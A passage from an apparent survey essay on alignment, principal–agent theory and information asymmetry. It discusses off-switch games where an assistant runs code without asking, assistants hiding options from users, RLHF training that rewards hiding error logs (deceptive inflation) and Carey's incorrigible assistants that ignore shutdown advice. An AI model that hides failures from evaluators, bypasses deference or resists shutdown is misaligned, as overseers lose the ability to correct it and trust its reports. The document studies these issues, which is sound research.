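The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well. If the assistant asked about legacy code, the human would refuse on version 1.0, where the code would work, and approve on version 2.0, where it fails. If she reversed her answers, she would also approve the modern code that crashes her computer.

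So an assistant with the same payoff as the human, working for a perfectly rational human, sometimes has a reason to bypass the off switch. Both players in this game know every number in the table and lack only a fact about the software, so neither is uncertain about values. The mathematics depends on who knows what, whether the missing knowledge concerns a preference or a fact.

This difference affects the choice of remedy. The human can say "version 2.0" in a second, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot write down her utility function correctly, so their robot has to learn it from her behaviour. The assistant's knowledge may be easy to state, as it is here, or may fill a hundred thousand lines of code.

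In the two extreme cases, one player's observation adds nothing to what the other can already infer about the state. The better-informed player can then decide alone, even if neither knows the whole state. Some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer if its own observation adds nothing, as in the original off-switch game, and some optimal pair has it never defer if the human's observation adds nothing.

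In the earlier example of the inventor whose lawyer shared her objective, her ignorance did no harm because she had nothing left to decide once he started work. The off switch gives the human a decision to make, and her ignorance can make that decision worse.

### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can defer less as the human learns more, contrary to what one might expect. A second version of the file example has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

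| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version number, she approves on version 2 and refuses on version 1. The assistant should then always defer, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for her to refuse only on 1.0 and for the assistant to run code A without asking, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

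Her new knowledge has made her answers better for code B and worse for code A. Previously she refused A on both 1.0 and 1.1, which left the players worse off by 1 in the first case and better off by 2 in the second. Now she would approve A on 1.1, where it does harm, and refuse it on 1.0, where it helps, so asking her about A has become worse than not asking.

A less informed assistant can also defer less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Fixing them always benefits a novice but benefits an expert only if there are many. An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs defers unless there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few.

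More information never lowers the best payoff the human and the AI can achieve together, as long as neither gains information at the other's expense. Additional messages never lower it either. However, deference can increase or decrease as the payoff rises.

Full communication removes the difficulty. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, the human can make every decision, and if the human can do the same, the assistant never needs to defer. In the first file example, one word from either player would raise the expected payoff to 2, the maximum possible.

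Partial communication has a less predictable effect on how often the assistant defers. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant may be in one of three situations, two of them rare. If it cannot send messages, it should always defer, and the expected payoff is 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it can tell the human which rare situation has occurred and act without asking in the common one, which raises the expected payoff to 9.75. If each rare situation has a probability of 1%, the assistant now defers only 2% of the time. With three messages, it can send a different one for each situation, so it can always defer again, and the expected payoff rises to 10.25.

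With the paper's numbers, the assistant with two messages could also earn 9.75 by always deferring, if it used one message for one rare situation and the other for everything else. This tie arises only from these particular numbers. Raising the smallest positive payoff by half breaks it in favour of less deference, so the general point still holds.

### A warehouse robot that does not ask

The players in the file example make the best use of what they know, but *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes two players who do not. A warehouse robot is about to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator cannot see this, and the robot does not know how she weighs safety against speed.

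The operator values a safe retrieval at 430 on average and a hazardous one at −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed. She would intervene only if she put the chance above 34%. Asking her would reduce the value by 100. The robot predicts that she would say yes, so it proceeds without asking and brings down the stack.

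They could have done better with the same sensors and the same two options by agreeing that the robot would ask only when it had detected a hazard. When the robot asked, she would know there was a hazard and stop it. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she has these preferences, but the agreement is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average, compared with never asking.

The failure depends on two restrictions in the model. First, the operator decides whether she is willing to intervene before she knows whether the robot has asked. A real operator who received an unexpected question would probably wonder why the robot asked it. Second, the robot can only proceed or ask. It cannot abandon the retrieval by itself, though it could in the off-switch game.

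Repetition can correct the problem because the operator learns from results, although the first result she learns from may be a collapsed stack. In the example, a normal retrieval followed by signs of instability is twice as likely if there is a hazard as if there is not. One such result raises her estimate of the probability of a hazard from 30% to 46%, enough to make her willing to intervene next time. The robot can also teach her by asking, since she can take a question in one round as a warning for the next.

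### Withholding observations

An assistant that shares the human's payoff might also control what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether the assistant would ever have a reason to show her less. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given her strictly more information.

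An assistant's best policy is often to reveal bad news. Suppose an assistant tries to install software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, she should not run it, since she would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere.

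An assistant that shares the human's objective may still hide information from her when it knows something she doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a program. There are six, but only two work with her other software, and only the assistant knows which. If it shows her all six and she picks at random, she has a one in three chance of choosing a version that works. If it hides the other four, either version she picks will work. When the assistant has no other way to tell her which versions work, every optimal pair of policies for the human and the assistant involves hiding something.

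Removing four items gives the human less information if she doesn't know why they are missing. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because she can tell which versions work. The authors therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids the second kind. The human doesn't have to understand the assistant's rule to benefit from it, since she can pick anything on the list.

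They find two further reasons to interfere, which can apply even if the assistant has no private information:

- **To learn her preferences.** A human is choosing between two computers, both with ordinary processors. The assistant makes one of them look like a machine with graphics processors, to see which kind she prefers, because it will later have to choose for her. An honest display would work only if she used her choice as a code for a preference that had nothing to do with the machines on offer.
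- **To make her decision easier.** A human has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. If she makes more mistakes when the difference seems small, she does slightly better with the summary. In the paper's model of human error, the expected payoffs are about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

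In one simulation, a human chooses among five products, and an assistant can hide some of them from her. Each product has one attribute that she can see and another that only the assistant might be able to see. Hiding a product stops her from choosing one that the assistant knows to be poor, but it also keeps her own knowledge of that product out of the choice. The more attributes the assistant could see, the more products it was best to hide. If it could see none, hiding any product lowered the payoff. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her.

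The first two reasons disappear if both players can tell each other everything without spending time or effort. Emmons and colleagues doubt this holds in practice, because messages take time to read and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. Their theorems concern optimal policies, which are generally intractable to compute. The theorems therefore show what a good assistant could have reason to do, not how often existing assistants do it.

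### Whether these are failures

The assistant that runs legacy code without asking has done nothing wrong by the standard of the shared payoff, since no other policy would earn more with the same information. But in one case out of four it runs that code on version 2.0, where the human would have refused if she had known the code was legacy. If alignment means acting in accordance with her intentions, as it does for LaCroix, those cases are failures, and unequal information is their only cause. They lower the players' payoff from 2, which they would earn if both knew everything, to 1.75. Forcing the assistant to defer every time would lower it to 1.

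The warehouse case is a plainer failure because a better policy was available. The robot and the operator wanted the same thing and could have achieved it, but they had not agreed on what a question would mean. If the robot had asked, the operator would have told it to go ahead. Neither a better reward function nor a stricter rule about deferring would solve this coordination problem.

Hiding items from a list is harder to judge. The human gets a working program, but she might reasonably want to know that the assistant has edited what she sees. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. In their examples, this would often have little downside. The assistant could mark four versions as incompatible instead of removing them, and it could label a fake choice between two computers as hypothetical, which would make it a question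 about her preferences.

These conclusions all assume that the human and the assistant share a payoff. Nobody can confirm this by watching the assistant run code without permission, because an assistant with a different objective might do the same. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in their model may represent only what the human acts to maximise, not everything she cares about. Their objectives would then be mismatched again, and the optimal policy might not be desirable.

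For this reason, some researchers treat deference as a requirement in its own right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an assistance game in which the human's message includes a shutdown instruction. The goal is an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. An agent that bypasses the human fails this standard even when doing so gives her higher utility.

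Such a rule accepts a small loss on every request to guard against a rare, larger one. In the first file example, requiring the assistant to defer every time reduces the human's payoff by 0.75 per request. If there is a 1% chance that the assistant has the wrong objective, the rule is worthwhile if such an assistant would reduce her payoff by more than about 75 per request by acting without asking, and if she would stop it when asked. The second condition is harder to meet, because she would have to recognise harmful code that only the assistant has examined.

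## How each condition can produce the other

In an assistance game, the AI always aims at the human's payoff and only has to learn what that payoff is. Developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the predominant method of aligning them. They train a reward model on evaluators' choices between two answers, or two records of a system at work, and then train the system to score well on the reward model. If the evaluators consistently misjudge something, their mistake becomes part of the system's objective.

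### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Suppose *s* is a complete record of what a system did and *G*(*s*) is its true value to the evaluator. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that she sees the whole record and prefers *s* to *s*′ with probability

*σ*(*β*(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′))), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

*β* measures how reliably she picks the better record. If *β* is 1 and one record is worth 2 more than the other, she picks the better one 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, developers can infer every difference in value from her choices, and so find the best policy.

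Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an evaluator who sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file. She forms a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*) about what happened and judges the work by its average value under that belief:

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*(*s*)) *G*(*s*′), summed over all records *s*′.

Training then maximises *J*_obs(*π*), the average of *G*_obs over the records that a policy *π* produces. The evaluator would want it to maximise *J*(*π*), the average of *G*. In other words, the system learns to do work that looks good to her. (This holds exactly if the same events always produce the same log and the developers have unlimited comparisons.)

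In the main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. It can also run the CUDA installation with a setting that hides error messages.

| What happened after the driver was in place | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | The driver's success and an error | −4 |
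| CUDA failed, error hidden | Only the driver's success | −5 |
| The assistant stopped | Only the driver's success | 1 |

The last two rows look the same to the evaluator. Suppose that when she sees such a log, she thinks a hidden failure and a decision to stop are equally likely. She then values it at (−5 + 1) ÷ 2 = −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three policies compare as follows:

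| Policy | True average, *J* | How it looks, *J*_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, and would do so for any suspicion below 5/6, because she would still rate a log that reports no failure above one that does.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if, compared with the truly best policy, it makes the evaluator overestimate the work by more on average and has a higher *J*_obs. Here the assistant that hides errors fails in half its runs, and each failure looks like −2 instead of −5, so she overestimates its work by 1.5 on average. She does not overestimate the honest assistant's work.

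A suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the best policy is to stop after the driver, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but she estimates it at −4.4. Trying and logging the error is worth −2.5, which she estimates correctly, so she prefers it to both silent policies. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. This is *overjustification*, in which a policy makes the evaluator underestimate the work by less than the best policy does, but is worth less. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

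They prove that whenever training prefers a worse policy to the best one in this way, at least one of the two problems must be present. For any policy, *J*_obs − *J* equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the trained policy than for the best one, because the trained policy looks at least as good but is worth less. The trained policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

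The evaluator in these examples has clear preferences, and nobody wrote them down wrongly, but she doesn't know what the assistant did. If she knew exactly which policy it was following and reasoned perfectly, *J*_obs would equal *J*. She would know that a silent log from an assistant that hides its errors always means a failure, and she would value hiding at 3, its true value. Lang and colleagues regard such knowledge and reasoning as unrealistic, but the case shows that unequal information can be the entire cause of a wrong objective.

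More careful answers from evaluators would not always help. Suppose an assistant can repair a program in two ways that look identical when they work, and the better repair occasionally triggers a visible warning. If evaluators prefer to see no warning, training favours the worse repair, which never triggers one, but if they prefer the warning, training favours any action that always triggers it. Lang and colleagues use a case of this form to show that sometimes no pattern of answers would lead training to the best action.

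### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Developers could instead try to work out what evaluators thought they saw. In an early experiment by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) point out that developers who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as approval of grasping, which is what the evaluators thought they had seen.

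Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four small simulations, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose a worse policy in all four, and the corrected version found the best one in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not fully determine the evaluator's values.

This ambiguity can remain however much feedback she gives. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched error messages off. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees a success, her feedback reveals only that their average value is 11. Values of 21 with the messages off and 1 with them on would fit that feedback equally well. Hiding errors would then be worth (21 − 5) ÷ 2 = 8 and logging them (1 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1.5, so the assistant would again hide them. In general,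 feedback cannot distinguish two sets of values if, whatever she observes, the difference between them averages to the same constant under her beliefs.

Lang and Forré make the correction more realistic. People don't assign probabilities to complete histories of a computer, so the evaluator in their model thinks in features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. She adds up the value of each feature, weighted by how strongly she believes it is present. Developers who know these beliefs can recover her values if the beliefs vary enough. For example, if every cup that looks intact to her also looks full, they cannot tell whether she values intact cups or full ones.

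An assumption can sometimes replace the missing variety. In another of their examples, an evaluator looks at a hand and a button on a small grid from one side and cannot tell a scene from its upside-down image. If she liked a press in one scene and disliked it equally in the other, the two would cancel out, and she would give the same feedback as if she cared about neither. The ambiguity disappears if developers assume that only presses matter to her and that she doesn't care which way up the scene is. That assumption may well be right, but it is a claim about her values that doesn't come from her feedback.

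Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could supply the features and estimate the beliefs in practice, but they have not tested this.

### Preferences and errors

Perhaps every misspecified objective is an information problem. The designers of the boat-racing system wanted it to finish the race but failed to convey this. On this view, a bad reward function always omits something its designers wanted, and a machine could learn what was omitted by observing people for long enough.

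Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, test this idea under generous conditions. Their machine is given a person's behaviour in every possible situation and only has to infer what she wants. It must find her reward function *R* and her *planner* *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together they must reproduce her behaviour *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*.

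Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest flight. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Low fares, and she doesn't mind waiting | She picks the best flight by her own standards |
| Low fares and short waits | She always overlooks the waiting time |
| Nothing in particular | She books the cheapest flight out of habit |
| High fares | She always picks the worst flight by her own standards |

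Each explanation predicts every booking correctly, but an assistant acting on the second would avoid long waits, while one acting on the fourth would look for the most expensive ticket. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward and produces the behaviour regardless.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that even a perfectly rational person's choice leaves some uncertainty about her goal if it suits more than one. Suppose a traveller either needs to leave in the morning or doesn't care when she leaves, and an assistant thinks these equally likely. There is one suitable flight in the morning and one in the evening. If she books the morning flight, the probability that she needed it is only two in three, because she might have booked it even if she didn't care. A few more bookings would settle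 whether she needs to leave in the morning, but not which explanation in the table is right, since all four predict the same bookings.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring simplicity does not help. Once a program can reproduce the traveller's behaviour, adding "and she wants exactly what she does" takes very little extra code. Turning any explanation into its opposite also takes little extra code, because the program only has to reverse her wants and then reverse how she pursues them.

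A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how much larger, and why. The formal results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but they don't prove it.

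Developers therefore need *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them, which makes the assumptions easy to miss in research. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated an agent's runs and often gave different ratings to runs with similar scores. The paper treats the differences as preferences that the score does not capture. This is plausible, but some of the differences may have come from lapses of attention, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

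Asking the traveller doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because her answers are also behaviour. If she says she hates long waits, the assistant still has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Those are good assumptions in most conversations about flights, so language helps a great deal in practice, as LaCroix argues it must. But it helps because the listener already shares assumptions with the speaker.

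The information claim is still partly right, because if the traveller does hate waiting and knows it, she has information that the assistant lacks. But the assistant cannot get that information just by watching her for longer. Even with perfect data on what she does, a designer who makes the wrong assumption about her errors will specify the wrong objective.

### Preferences that are not settled

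The claim is harder to defend when a person has not made up her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Schuman and Ludwig in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also describe experiments in which Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side.

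Suppose a direct flight costs 120 dollars more than one with a long wait. If the assistant first asks the traveller about the dinner the wait would make her miss, she says avoiding the wait is worth 150 dollars to her, which favours the direct flight. If it first asks about her budget, she says 90, which favours the cheaper one. If she had no figure in mind beforehand and would stand by either answer, neither is a mistake, and before it asked, there was no fact about which flight she preferred that she could have told the assistant.

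Unsettled preferences are a different problem from one that Lang and Forré mention, in which people have values but cannot fully access them or express them as numbers. Better questions might bring out values that people already have, but when preferences are unsettled, the questions help to create the answer.

One could define the true objective as whatever she would want if she knew everything relevant. This works when every fair way of informing her leads to the same answer, which may well be true of the preferences in AcCoRD that form only after an agent mentions a fact. It doesn't work for the traveller whose answer depends on the order of two equally relevant questions.

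LaCroix's condition (a) compares the agent's objective with the principal's true objective, and here the principal does not have one yet. Condition (b) does not describe the difficulty either, because neither party is withholding or missing a fact about what she wants. The delegation can still go badly, because an assistant trained to win her approval might learn to ask first about her budget if cheap flights are easier to find. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent manipulates people when it steers them into situations where their choices serve their own reward function badly. Because she has no settled reward function, we cannot use that test to tell whether the assistant has manipulated her.

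### Different goals widen the gap

Different objectives can also produce missing information, as two of LaCroix's cases show. A mechanic tells a car owner that several parts need replacing. He earns more from unnecessary work, and she doesn't know enough about cars to tell whether the work is needed. An estate agent wins a listing by promising the homeowner too high a price, and that price then makes the house harder to sell.

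The car owner would know less than the mechanic even if he wanted what she wants, but a difference in objectives can keep her from learning what he knows. Suppose half of all cars with a certain rattle need a 50-dollar clamp and the other half need a 600-dollar exhaust. A mechanic who shared her objective would tell her which one her car needs. One who prefers the expensive job has reason to say "exhaust" every time. If she understands his incentives, she learns nothing from his answer and still thinks the chances are even. If she trusts him, she ends up with a false belief half the time. The estate agent's client also ends up with a false belief, about the price, that he might not have had before he met the agent.

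This is only a tendency. An assistant that shares its user's goal may hide incompatible programs from her for her benefit, and one that earns a commission may show her documents out of self-interest. As in the theory of cheap talk, much depends on whether the principal can check what the agent tells her.

The two directions can also combine. Before training, the assistant in the CUDA example logs its failures. The evaluator's limited view then produces an objective that favours hiding failures, so they disappear from the log. If developers use those logs to collect a second round of feedback, it will be based on poorer information than the first. The process may stop if an evaluator discovers the trick and becomes suspicious enough that hiding failures no longer improves the assistant's ratings. But too much suspicion can also cause problems, as the overjustification example shows.

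### Wrong priors in assistance games

Assistance games should avoid all this, because the assistant never adopts a fixed reward. But it still needs initial beliefs about what the human might want (a *prior*) and a rule for updating them. The theorems about when deferring to the human is worthwhile assume that both are correct.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they are not. In its simplest game, an assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*. *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the assistant decides which to take. If the assistant is programmed correctly and the human makes almost no mistakes, they earn 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, or about 1.5 on average.

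Suppose there is a 10% chance that a programmer wrote a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty assistant believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. In 5% of games the result is −50, and the average falls to about 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Letting her tell the assistant to shut down doesn't help. The faulty assistant believes that the risky action is worth more than shutting down whether *θ* is 0 or 1, so nothing she could tell it about *θ* would give it a reason to obey. If programmers instead force it to obey shutdown instructions, she can recommend the safe action and shut it down when it ignores her. She then earns 1 in the 90% of games in which the program is correct and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the assistant can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

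Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose a robot's action will gain or lose 10, and the robot puts the chance of a loss at one in a thousand when the true chance is 40%. The robot thinks the human gives the wrong advice 1% of the time. When she says "stop", the robot raises its estimate of the chance of a loss to about 9%. It still expects to gain 8.2 on average, so it goes ahead.

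A second warning would raise the robot's estimate of the chance of a loss to about 91% if the robot treated it as independent evidence. If the robot assumed that she was repeating the same mistake, the second warning would not change the estimate. If it had completely ruled out a loss from the start, no number of warnings would change its estimate.

Tests of the robot's beliefs can miss such errors. In one proposal that Carey discusses, the robot follows orders for a trial period and afterwards trusts its own model only if the model predicted the orders well. But suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. If the human orders the good one every time, the model predicts every order correctly. The robot passes the test and then always performs the bad action.

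*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger for agents that modify themselves. An agent might discard a concept such as consent because it can earn reward without it, and then treat corrections about consent as noise. The paper offers this as part of a theoretical classification and does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

An assistant that is certain of the wrong *θ* behaves exactly like one with a fixed wrong reward function, so it could be described either as ignorant of the human's objective or as pursuing a different one. The human cannot correct it by telling it the true *θ*, because she has already done so and it did not believe her. For her, the assistant's ignorance has the same effect as a mismatch of objectives.

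### Whether either condition reduces to the other

The claim that misspecified objectives are information problems is right about the CUDA assistant, whose objective is wrong only because of what the evaluator could not see. The claim is only partly right when a designer mistakes people's errors for preferences, and it fails when people's preferences are unsettled. It also fails for Carey's programmer, who knew the correct sign but typed the wrong one. Calling that a failure to convey information would make "information problem" mean no more than "wrong objective". If the claim is meant to cover every mismatch, it also fails for the booking company that deliberately told its assistant to favour airlines that pay commission.

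Unequal information can do harm even when goals are the same. In LaCroix's number-guessing game, the players want the same thing and usually lose. If we counted the guesser's pursuit of the wrong number as a mismatch in goals, "mismatch" would cover any bad result.

So LaCroix is right that the two conditions are conceptually separate, and he accepts that in practice the axes "co-produce each other". But his claim that each axis isolates a distinct mechanism is too strong. In the CUDA example, a single mechanism starts with missing information and ends with a wrong objective. An auditor would find a fault on the information axis before training and on both axes afterwards.

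Which condition came first also affects how a fix works. If developers show the evaluator complete records after training, she will see the hidden errors, but the assistant will keep hiding errors from the log until the developers collect new feedback and retrain it. By contrast, paying the mechanic a fixed salary removes his reason to mislead the car owner, and he may then tell her what is wrong with her car.

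## Several principals and several agents

A car owner who consults a mechanic is one principal with one agent. An AI system usually serves more than one principal. An assistant that recommends flights may serve a *developer* that trained the model, a *deployer*, such as a booking company, that offers it to customers, and a *user* who wants a ticket. The flights also affect people who never use the assistant, such as those who live near the airport. The assistant may pass parts of the work to other AI agents, or compete with agents that serve someone else.

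### Aligned for whom

For LaCroix, alignment is always relative to a principal, so his condition (a) can hold for one principal and not for another. If an assistant always sold the sponsored flight, condition (a) would hold for the traveller but not for the booking company, even though the assistant has only one objective function.

He doubts that an appeal to "human values" can settle whose interests should prevail. If the phrase means values that everyone shares, each additional person makes the set smaller. Suppose each member of a group would accept 80 of 100 possible itineraries, and their tastes are unrelated. Ten people would agree on about 11 itineraries, and twenty would agree on about one. Everyone may share more abstract values, such as fairness, but these are too vague to serve as an objective for choosing flights.

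Averaging people's preferences doesn't solve this either, and LaCroix objects that developers who use human feedback usually do that. Suppose half of travellers would pay 300 dollars to avoid a long wait, and the other half would pay nothing. An assistant that assumed everyone would pay the average of 150 dollars would book them all a direct flight that cost 100 dollars more, which wastes 100 dollars for every traveller who doesn't mind waiting. If the direct flight cost 200 dollars more, the assistant would book everyone the long wait, and the travellers who hate waiting would each be 100 dollars worse off.

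These disagreements are one of two reasons for his scaling hypothesis, that alignment gets harder as AI systems become more general and serve a wider range of people. The other is that people know less about what such systems do. A more general model encounters more situations unlike its training data, and each new setting has its own laws and norms. Larger models are also harder to audit, and the expertise and computing power needed to understand them are concentrated in a few institutions, which leaves everyone else less able to understand them.

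The hypothesis is most convincing when one decision has to serve everybody. A city has only one plan for its police patrols, so residents who want different plans cannot all get what they want. But travellers don't have to agree about waiting, because the assistant can ask each of them and book accordingly. Greater generality may even help, since a model that understands ordinary speech can learn about preferences that a booking form has no field for. So more diverse users need not make alignment harder unless they have to share one result.

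In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling name four parties to alignment: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant aligned with its user if it benefits her when she asks and in the way she expects. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for alignment, because the other parties also have claims. A system is misaligned if it favours one party at another's expense. For example, an assistant could favour its developer over the user by steering her towards the developer's other products, or favour the user over society by helping her buy every seat on a flight and resell them.

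The account needs a standard for what each party may fairly expect. A booking company has a legitimate interest in earning money, and if the assistant recommended the sponsored flight only when two flights were equally good, the company would gain without making anyone worse off. It is less clear whether the company may fairly expect that recommendation if the sponsored flight costs five dollars more and the commission pays for a service travellers use for free.

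One response is to agree on a fair procedure for making such decisions, even if people still disagree about values. LaCroix takes this idea from later work by Gabriel and Keeling, and accepts that it could reduce conflict between principals. But he replies that developers would still have imperfect proxies, and people would still have too little information to check the results.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reports Gabriel and Keeling's observation that standard accounts of alignment tend to leave out systems that advance the developer's interests at the user's expense. The paper suggests that developers may owe users the *fiduciary* duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, which apply to people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interest. Two of these correspond closely to LaCroix's conditions. A duty of loyalty would restrict the objectives that a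 developer may give an assistant, and a duty of candour would require the developer to tell the traveller about a commission.

### Common agency

Economists call it *common agency* when one agent has several principals. This can cost a principal money even when she has all the relevant information. When the inventor in the patent example could see how hard her lawyer worked, she paid him 10 and kept 70 (in thousands of dollars). Suppose a second inventor hires the same lawyer, who has time to work hard on only one application. Her patent is worth 60, so hard work would raise its expected value from 24 to 48, and she would pay up to 24 for it. The first inventor now has to pay the lawyer 24 instead of 10 for the same work, which leaves her with 56.

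Principals can also leave the monitoring to one another. Suppose an assistant's biased recommendations cost each of 100 travellers five dollars a year. An audit costing 200 dollars would save them 500 dollars in total, but no traveller would gain by paying for it alone. The bias may therefore continue even though the travellers could easily afford the audit together.

### One or many on each side

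Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by the number of people and the number of AI systems. Their report is about the risk that AI could cause human extinction, but the classification also fits ordinary tasks:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One human stakeholder | *Single/single*: a traveller uses one assistant | *Single/multi*: she uses one assistant for flights and another for hotels |
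| Several human stakeholders | *Multi/single*: she and the booking company both give instructions to one assistant | *Multi/multi*: many travellers' assistants compete for the same seats |

An institution can count as a single stakeholder if its members agree well enough to act as one. Critch and Krueger consider it an open question when institutions meet this condition.

They think successful delegation depends on three human abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do, *instruction* is the ability to tell it what to do, and *control* is the ability to keep or regain command when the other two fail, for instance by unplugging the machine. Comprehension requires information to flow from the system to the person, and instruction requires it to flow from the person to the system. Control is not a matter of information, and the factory owner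 in Wiener's example lacked control as well as information.

Most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had dealt with the single/single case when Critch and Krueger warned that this case was unlikely to last. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, they argue, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the *multiplicity thesis*. It describes today's language models fairly well, since several companies sell comparable ones to many customers.

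The thesis doesn't show that researchers must study the other cases in advance, because people might manage to coordinate without new technical tools. As an example of successful coordination, Critch and Krueger cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which trading programs belonging to competing investors contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but argue that it is wise to prepare for the harder one. The ozone precedent is less reassuring if AI systems act much faster than pollution accumulates, since people would not have 14 years to react.

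### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes the multi/multi case. Each principal in the model has one agent, and only the agents act. A *delegation game* consists of the agents' available strategies, a utility function *u* for each agent, and a utility function *û* for each principal, which measures how much she likes what the agents do.

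They distinguish problems of *control*, in which an agent fails to act according to its principal's preferences, from problems of *cooperation*, in which the agents work badly together. Each can come from a lack of alignment or a lack of capability:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similar are the preferences of the agent and its principal? | How well does the agent pursue its own preferences? |
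| Cooperation | How similar are the agents' preferences to one another? | How well can the agents overcome their differences? |

In their main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, A, and the beachfront, B. A car gets 6 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront, but congestion costs each car 3 if both take A and 2 if both take B. The first number in each pair is the payoff of car 1:

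| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
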